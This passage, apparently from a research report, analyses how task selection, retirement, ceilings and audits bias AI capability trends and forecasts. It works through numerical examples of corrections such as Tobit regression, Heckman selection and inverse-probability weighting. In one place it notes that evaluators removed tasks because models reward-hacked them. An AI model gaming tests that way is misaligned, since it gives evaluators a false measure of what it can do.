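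An error in the doubling time D is multiplied by the number of doublings needed to reach the target, so it grows for more distant targets. An error in the current horizon shifts the forecast date by the same amount for every target. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon on the new suite runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, using the low end delays every forecast date by 119 days, and using the high end brings it forward by 155 days.

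A false bend distorts a forecast more than a wrong slope does, because a bend is a change in the doubling time, and a forecaster who believes in one may expect the change to continue. Suppose the true doubling time stays at 131 days. One forecaster uses a constant value that is 10% too short. Another sees a bend and assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Doublings ahead | True waiting time | Doubling time 10% too short | False bend |
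|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 655 days | 590 days | 536 days |
| 10 | 1,310 days | 1,179 days | 853 days |
| 20 | 2,620 days | 2,358 days | 1,151 days |

The wrong slope makes every forecast 10% too early. With the false bend, the error grows from 18% to 56%, and it keeps growing. If r is the ratio of each doubling time to the last, the total for an unlimited number of doublings is

D · (1 + r + r² + …) = D / (1 − r)

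With D = 131 and r = 0.9, this comes to 1,310 days. The second forecaster expects an infinite horizon on the day the true horizon completes its tenth doubling.

Task selection can produce bends of this kind. Deleting unsolved tasks makes a steady trend seem to speed up towards the newest models. Joining two suites can also produce a bend. The joined METR series gives doubling times of 222, 174 and 113 days, so a forecaster who trusts it may expect the next to be shorter still. The old suite's doubling times of 203, 211 and 115 days look more like a single change to a new constant pace.

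There are also good reasons to expect a real bend. Todd reports that many people think horizon growth should eventually become faster than exponential, because the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks should also work for tasks of several months. That argument may be right, but it also makes it easy to accept a bend that is only a measurement artifact.

### The forecasting record

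Forecasters have mostly erred in the other direction. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher number in case the faster recent pace was real. By March, after an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra expected a year-end time horizon of more than 100 hours.

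METR published its new suite between the two forecasts. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the formula gives a time horizon of about 22 hours at the end of 2026 if the doubling time is 196 days, 45 hours if it is 131 days, and 124 hours if it is 89 days. The shortest of METR's new doubling times would therefore have given a forecast similar to Cotra's revised one before Opus 4.6 came out.

Opus 4.6's score was too imprecise to show which doubling time was right. For a model released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the three doubling times imply horizons of 7.0, 8.0 and 9.7 hours, all within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra also had evidence from larger projects. AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had moved a large game to a new platform, which would take people weeks or months. But these projects were unusually well specified, and people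 hear about successes more than failures.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored a broader set of AI forecasts, spanning 18 months, and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Todd himself had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

There are exceptions. Early in 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. According to Mowshowitz, the same forecaster expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

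A record like this shows that forecasters as a group were too cautious about the scores models would get. It can't show that the measured trends are unbiased, because the outcomes come from benchmarks with the same selection problems. Suppose true horizons double every seven months, but a faulty suite shows them doubling every five. Forecasters who correctly expect seven will look too cautious every year, while those who copy the faulty trend will look accurate.

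Two errors can also cancel. Suppose a forecaster takes a doubling time of 131 days from a suite on which the true value was 165 days, and assumes it will stay constant. If progress then speeds up to a doubling time of 131 days, the forecast will be accurate even though both the estimate and the assumption were wrong.

Outcomes that don't come from benchmarks are a better check. Among the forecasts that Todd scored, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. No inclusion or retirement rule can raise a company's revenue, so this supports the view that forecasters had underestimated AI's advance. But it is weak evidence about the doubling time, since revenue also depends on prices, computing capacity and how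 fast customers adopt a product.

By contrast, data on real work inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons than Epoch's index implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that models handle with 80% success at OpenAI and Google with the horizons implied by the same models' scores on the index. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on September 1, 2026, the index implied 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9 minutes.

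A 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real-work horizons matters for forecasts even if both grow equally fast. The gap is about five doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, real work would reach any given horizon about 22 months after the benchmark trend does. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that slower growth continues, the benchmark trend overstates how fast the real-work horizon is growing as well as how long it is.

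Naam's comparison is weak because it converts an index into hours at a range where METR's suite no longer gives reliable horizons, and because, as critics suggested, some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks shorten an 80% horizon more than a 50% one. In the simple model with σ = 2, the 80% horizon is 41% shorter if 10% of the tasks are impossible, and there is no 80% horizon if 20% are. Just under 20% of the tasks would have to be impossible to explain the whole 33-fold gap. The slower growth is harder to explain this way, because a constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the June and October horizons by the same factor.

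## Sampling rules and statistical corrections

Evaluators can prevent much of the bias in a capability trend by deciding in advance how tasks enter and leave a suite. Analysts who have only the published scores can correct some of the remaining bias, but each correction needs either a record of the missing tasks or an assumption about them.

### Sampling from a defined population

A suite can represent a population of work only if someone has defined that population. An evaluator could list every task that engineers at several companies finished last year, group the tasks by length, and draw 50 at random from each group. Drawing equally from every group provides enough long tasks, and it doesn't bias a time horizon because the rule depends only on length.

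Random sampling removes the bias from choosing tasks that suit AI agents, provided that sampled tasks are still counted when the evaluator can't run them. Suppose the evaluator can't run 20 of the 50 longest tasks because they depend on conversations with colleagues. The success rate on the other 30 describes only 60% of the longest tasks. Publishing this share for every length band would show whether practical requirements exclude a higher proportion of long tasks than short ones, which could make a trend too steep.

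The method is hard to carry out because companies have to open their records and many sampled tasks will be difficult to set up. METR doesn't sample this way, and it made its January 2026 update without rigid selection criteria. Afterward, it wrote that the work had shown the importance of defining the distribution of tasks. Its principles for choosing tasks are spread across the original study, the instructions to contributors and a post on other domains. Nguyen and Fithian put representativeness first on their checklist for judging whether time horizons measure what people want them to, but they assume it in their own analysis.

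Task weights also determine which population of tasks a success rate describes. Suppose a suite has one family of 25 similar tasks and 25 unrelated tasks, and a model solves 80% of the family and 40% of the rest. Counting every task equally gives a success rate of 60%, which describes a task picked at random from the suite. Counting every family equally, with each unrelated task as its own family, gives 42%, which describes a task from a randomly picked family. METR's square-root weights give 47%. The most accurate figure depends on how common tasks like those in the large family are in the target distribution.

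### Fixing the rules before the scores

If evaluators write down their inclusion rules before they see any scores, they can't drop a task because models failed it or solved it. The SWAA developers came close to this by finishing their tasks before running a model. METR added 73 new tasks to its suite after they passed quality checks that don't use model scores. However, it removed or changed some other tasks because they were easy to reward-hack, which people often discover by watching models.

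A drawback of fixed rules is that evaluators will find some task faults only after models have run. The rules can allow for this by having reviewers judge a suspect task without knowing which models solved it. Evaluators can also publish the trend with and without the repair.

Evaluators still need to make tasks hard enough to be informative. In an experiment on chains of steps, Zhao did this by adjusting the length of the chains, without selecting individual tasks by their results. In a trial on 20 tasks, the open model gpt-oss-20b got the first 24 steps right in every run, so Zhao followed rules set in advance and lengthened the chains to 48 and 96 steps, then ran the experiment on 100 new tasks. Adjusting length this way is easy when a program generates the tasks and much harder when people write each one by hand.

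### Auditing solved and unsolved tasks alike

Auditing only failures biases scores upwards, and auditing a random sample of both failures and successes avoids this. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks, and reviewers examine 50 of its successes and 50 of its failures. They find that 20 of the failures were on impossible tasks and 5 of the successes were wrong answers that the tests accepted.

Failures appear to be faulty at four times the rate of successes, but there are only a quarter as many of them, so scaling up gives about 40 faulty results in each group. Removing the 40 impossible tasks and rescoring the 40 false successes as failures leaves 360 successes on 460 tasks, or 78%. The original score was 80%, and auditing only the failures would have raised it to 87%.

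This audit covers 100 tasks, fewer than the 138 in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. The estimate is imprecise, because five faults in a sample of 50 are consistent with about 17 to 85 faults among all 400 successes. To correct a trend, reviewers would also need samples from short and long tasks and from early and late models. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro isn't a random sample either, because an automated filter chose the tasks for close review.

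### Keeping unsolved and retired tasks

Deleting valid tasks that no model solves creates a false acceleration in measured capability. Keeping them prevents this, but uses computing time on attempts that nearly all fail. An evaluator can halve that time by running a random half of the unsolved tasks and counting each one twice.

Evaluators have to choose at random which tasks get fewer attempts. If they instead run fewer attempts on tasks that look hopeless, analyses that need several runs per task will lose those tasks. In one of Zhao's examples, a task's chance of entering the analysis equals the model's chance of solving it. The estimated repeated-run parameter is then 1.73, although the true value is 1.

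Evaluators can use retired tasks as anchor tasks, which they keep unchanged to put different versions of a suite on one scale. Anchors also help isolate the effects of other changes. When METR switched its evaluation software from Vivaria to Inspect, it ran five models on the original tasks with both programs, so a change of tasks could not explain any difference in scores. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, but only three individual tasks gave significantly different results. METR took this as evidence that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the software around them.

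Anchors are of little use once the old models are no longer available. METR ran its new tasks on o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 before OpenAI withdrew those models. Evaluators could routinely run every model on a reserve of harder tasks while it is still available, even if it fails almost all of them.

Akhtar and colleagues call for explicit criteria for retiring or revising a benchmark. Their distinction between saturation and stagnation suggests retiring one only when the top models are tied and their scores are near the ceiling. In a stagnant benchmark, the top models are tied well below the ceiling, and a new kind of model may break the tie. Retiring such a benchmark would remove a test that is still hard.

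### Publishing a log of exclusions

A log of exclusions would list every rejected or retired task with its length, the reason for the decision, any model results, and whether the person deciding had seen those results. The log shows how many tasks are missing and of what kind, which most statistical corrections need, though it doesn't remove bias by itself. It takes little work to keep. Publishing the tasks could let developers train on them, but their lengths and the reasons for exclusion are usually safe to release.

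*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) lists opaque dataset curation among the structural flaws of AI evaluation. METR is more open than that. Its results page links to its analysis code and to raw data for both versions of the suite, so outsiders can compare the two. But the January announcement gives only general reasons for removing tasks, without saying which reason applied to which task.

### Tobit regression for floors and ceilings

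If the data still include scores at a floor or ceiling, analysts can use what is now called Tobit regression. It assumes that an underlying quantity follows a straight line with normally distributed errors, and that the data show this quantity only up to a limit. *Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables* (Tobin, 1958) introduced the method for household purchases of durable goods, on which many households had spent nothing.

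For a benchmark with a ceiling c, let m be the score that the trend line predicts for a model's release date, and let σ be the standard deviation of scores around the line. Each model contributes one factor to the likelihood:

- a score y below the ceiling contributes φ((y − m)/σ)/σ, the height of the bell curve at that score
- a score at the ceiling contributes 1 − Φ((c − m)/σ), the probability that the underlying score is at or above c

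The analyst chooses the line and the σ that maximize the product of the factors. A score at the ceiling therefore counts as "at least this high".

Greene's textbook chapter *Limited Dependent Variables* illustrates censoring with a 20,000-seat arena that sells out a quarter of the time and has an average attendance of 18,000. Demand exceeds attendance on sold-out nights, so average demand is higher, at about 18,360 under a censored normal distribution.

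Suppose five successive models have underlying scores of 50, 70, 90, 110 and 130 on a benchmark that stops at 100. A least-squares line through the recorded scores rises by 13 points per model instead of 20. Greene reports a rule of thumb that dividing this slope by the share of cases below the limit often approximates the Tobit estimate. Three of the five models are below the limit, so the corrected slope is 13 / 0.6, or about 22 points per model.

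Ignoring the limit can make predictions much less accurate. *High-dimensional Censored Regression via the Penalized Tobit Likelihood* (2022) compared methods in 30 simulated settings. The prediction error of ordinary least squares was nearly double or more that of methods that allowed for censoring. Dropping the scores at the limit doesn't solve the problem, because it turns censoring into truncation. Near the ceiling, only the models that happened to score low would remain.

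Standard Tobit regression needs a known limit, but errors in an answer key can leave a benchmark's real ceiling unknown. *Censored Regression Models with Unobserved Stochastic Censoring Thresholds* extends the method to unknown limits, but this requires estimating their distribution too.

Greene warns that estimates may also be wrong, even in large samples, if the errors are not normally distributed or their spread varies. For tables with many missing scores, like those behind composite indices, *Clipped Matrix Completion* (2018) notes that no theory justifies using Tobit to fill the gaps, and develops a different method for data with a ceiling.

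### Truncated likelihoods

When cases beyond a known cut-off are missing altogether, an analyst can use a truncated likelihood. This divides the bell curve's height at each remaining case by the probability that a case falls on the retained side of the cut-off.

Greene uses an example from a 1987 newspaper article, which reported that American households with incomes of at least $100,000 averaged $142,000 and made up 2% of all households. Assuming that the logarithm of income follows a bell curve, Greene calculates an average of $25,554 for all households, close to the official figure of about $25,000. The calculation uses the 2% figure, which is the kind of information an exclusion log would provide.

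The same approach can correct for screening. Suppose a benchmark admitted only tasks that a model with a one-hour horizon had failed, and a later model solves 20% of the benchmark's four-hour tasks. In the simple model with σ = 2, ignoring the screening gives an estimated horizon of 1.2 hours. But the screening model could solve 16% of all four-hour tasks, and the later model can solve those too. Adding 20% of the other 84% gives the later model a success rate of 33% on all four-hour tasks, and a horizon of about 2.1 hours. For any σ between 1.8 and 2.9, the corrected horizon is between 2.1 and 2.4 hours.

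Real screening rarely has such a clean cut-off, because the models in a panel fail different questions and each model's results vary by chance between runs. The correction also can't recover the best model's horizon if the evaluator deletes every question that model fails, because its score is then always 100%.

### Heckman's selection model

Sometimes a task's chance of staying depends on several features rather than a single cut-off. Economists face this problem with wages, which they observe only for people who work. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) proposed a correction that uses ordinary regression and applied it to women's labour supply.

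For a task suite, the outcome y could be a task's difficulty for AI, estimated from model results. The method has three steps:

1. Use all candidate tasks, including rejected ones, to estimate each task's probability of being kept. A probit model does this by writing the probability as Φ(g), where g is a weighted sum of recorded features such as length and topic.
2. For every task in the suite, calculate λ = φ(g)/Φ(g), which is large for tasks that were unlikely to be kept.
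3. Regress y on task length and any other relevant features, with λ as an extra variable.

The third step uses the equation

E[y | kept] = predicted difficulty + ρσ · λ

Here σ is the standard deviation of difficulty around its predicted value, and ρ is the correlation between the unrecorded influences on selection and on difficulty. If evaluators tend to keep tasks that are easy for AI in ways the recorded features don't show, ρ is negative. The regression estimates the product ρσ, which separates the effect of selection from the effect of length.

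The method works well only with a variable that affects whether a task is kept but not whether models can solve it. If length is the only feature in both regressions, λ is a curved function of length, and the analyst can't easily tell a selection effect from a real bend in how difficulty changes with length, such as the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes.

Reviewer strictness could be such a variable if evaluators assign reviewers at random. Suppose strict reviewers keep 50% of their tasks and lenient ones keep 90%, and a model solves 50% of the tasks that strict reviewers kept but 46% of those that lenient reviewers kept. The model succeeds more often on the more tightly selected tasks, so reviewers are tending to keep tasks that are easy for AI. Applying the same correction to success rates gives an estimate of about 45% for all candidate tasks. Anyone who builds a suite with several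 reviewers could collect this information with little extra work by randomising the assignments and saving the details of rejected tasks.

### Weighting by the chance of being kept

An evaluator who keeps only some of the candidate tasks can correct the success rate by giving each kept task a weight of one divided by its chance of being kept. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson set out this method for survey samples in 1952. Suppose an evaluator has 40 easy and 60 hard candidates, and keeps all the easy ones and a random third of the hard ones. A model solves 32 of the 40 easy tasks and 4 of the 20 hard tasks that were kept. Its raw success rate is 36 out of 60, or 60%. Each hard task had a one-in-three chance of being kept, so it counts three times, and the corrected rate is 44%.

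A task with a 5% chance of being kept counts 20 times, so small chances make the result unstable. The kept tasks must also be typical of the rejected ones within each group. If the evaluator had chosen the 20 most approachable hard tasks, tripling their weight would make the whole group seem more approachable than it is. Zhao warns that one can't tell from outcomes alone whether selection meets the conditions for an unbiased estimate.

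If a kind of task had no chance of being kept, none of these methods can correct for its absence. Suppose a suite never admits tasks that require a conversation with a person. Models might solve 80% of such tasks or none, and the published data would be identical either way. Inverse-probability weighting would require dividing by zero, and there would be no task to weight. Tobit regression needs the missing cases to be in the data, even if only recorded as limits. A truncated likelihood would give an answer, but only by assuming that conversation tasks lie on the same difficulty curve as the remaining tasks. Heckman's model would need a similar assumption, because even the most lenient reviewer keeps no conversation tasks.

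### Bounds

An analyst can calculate a range that shows how much the missing tasks could change the result. Suppose an evaluator starts with 100 tasks of eight hours each and drops 30 because no model solved them. A model solves 35 of the other 70, or 50%. If all 30 dropped tasks were valid, its success rate should be 35%. If an audit finds that half were valid, the rate is 35 out of 85, or 41%.

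The same calculation can bound a doubling time. The table adds a model released 14 months earlier, which solved 10 of the 70 remaining tasks, and converts success rates into horizons using σ = 2.

| Valid tasks among the 30 dropped | Newer model's success rate | Older model's success rate | Newer model's horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 14% | 8.0 hours | 6.6 months |
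| 15 | 41% | 12% | 5.9 hours | 7.3 months |
| 30 | 35% | 10% | 4.7 hours | 7.8 months |

The newer model's horizon could be as much as 41% shorter than published, while the doubling time is at most 19% longer. Including the dropped tasks reduces both models' success rates, so part of the error cancels in the trend.

A small audit can narrow these bounds. If reviewers examine ten of the dropped tasks at random and find five valid, then probably 7 to 23 of the 30 dropped tasks are valid, and the newer model's success rate is between 38% and 45%. If the evaluator had instead dropped the 30 tasks before running any model, the newer model might have solved all, some or none of them, so its success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Both ranges assume that the 35 recorded successes are genuine, which is another reason to audit successes.

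### Using only benchmarks older than the model

Scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release limits how far selection can depend on that model's results, because its failures can't have helped decide which questions the benchmark admitted. The rule also means that models used to screen a benchmark's questions aren't scored on that benchmark.

The rule removes only part of the selection effect. It still admits models that share a screening model's weaknesses, as well as the first models released after a screened benchmark, whose measured horizons the screening shortens most. Evaluators also sometimes remove or repair tasks after seeing a new model's results, so the rule has to apply to the benchmark as it existed when that model was released.

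Ho and colleagues' list of benchmark release dates shows that the rule would affect models unevenly. Sixteen of the benchmarks came out before GPT-4 in March 2023, only two more before GPT-4o in May 2024, and another 21 before GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 would keep all its scores, but GPT-4o would lose any it had on the 21 newer benchmarks. Many of the older benchmarks were already too easy to distinguish the leading models of 2024.

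The rule also weakens the links between benchmarks. In the three-model example of how the Epoch Capabilities Index joins two benchmarks, only models A and B have scores on both. If they came out before the new benchmark, the rule deletes their scores on it, and nothing connects model C to the old scale. An evaluator could run C on the old benchmark, but its expected score there is 98%, so close to the ceiling that one lucky answer could distort its estimated capability.

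The risk of training on test material also grows as questions age, because developers have had longer to collect them, deliberately or not. If memorised answers raise a newer model's score from 80% to 85%, its log-odds rise by 0.35, which looks like four months of progress if log-odds normally rise by one unit a year.

Evaluators could reduce that risk by writing tasks before a model's release and keeping them private until they test the model. Such tasks are older than the model but unlikely to be in its training data. They are expensive because evaluators need a new set for each generation of models and may be able to use it only once per developer, since running a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers, where they are no longer secret.
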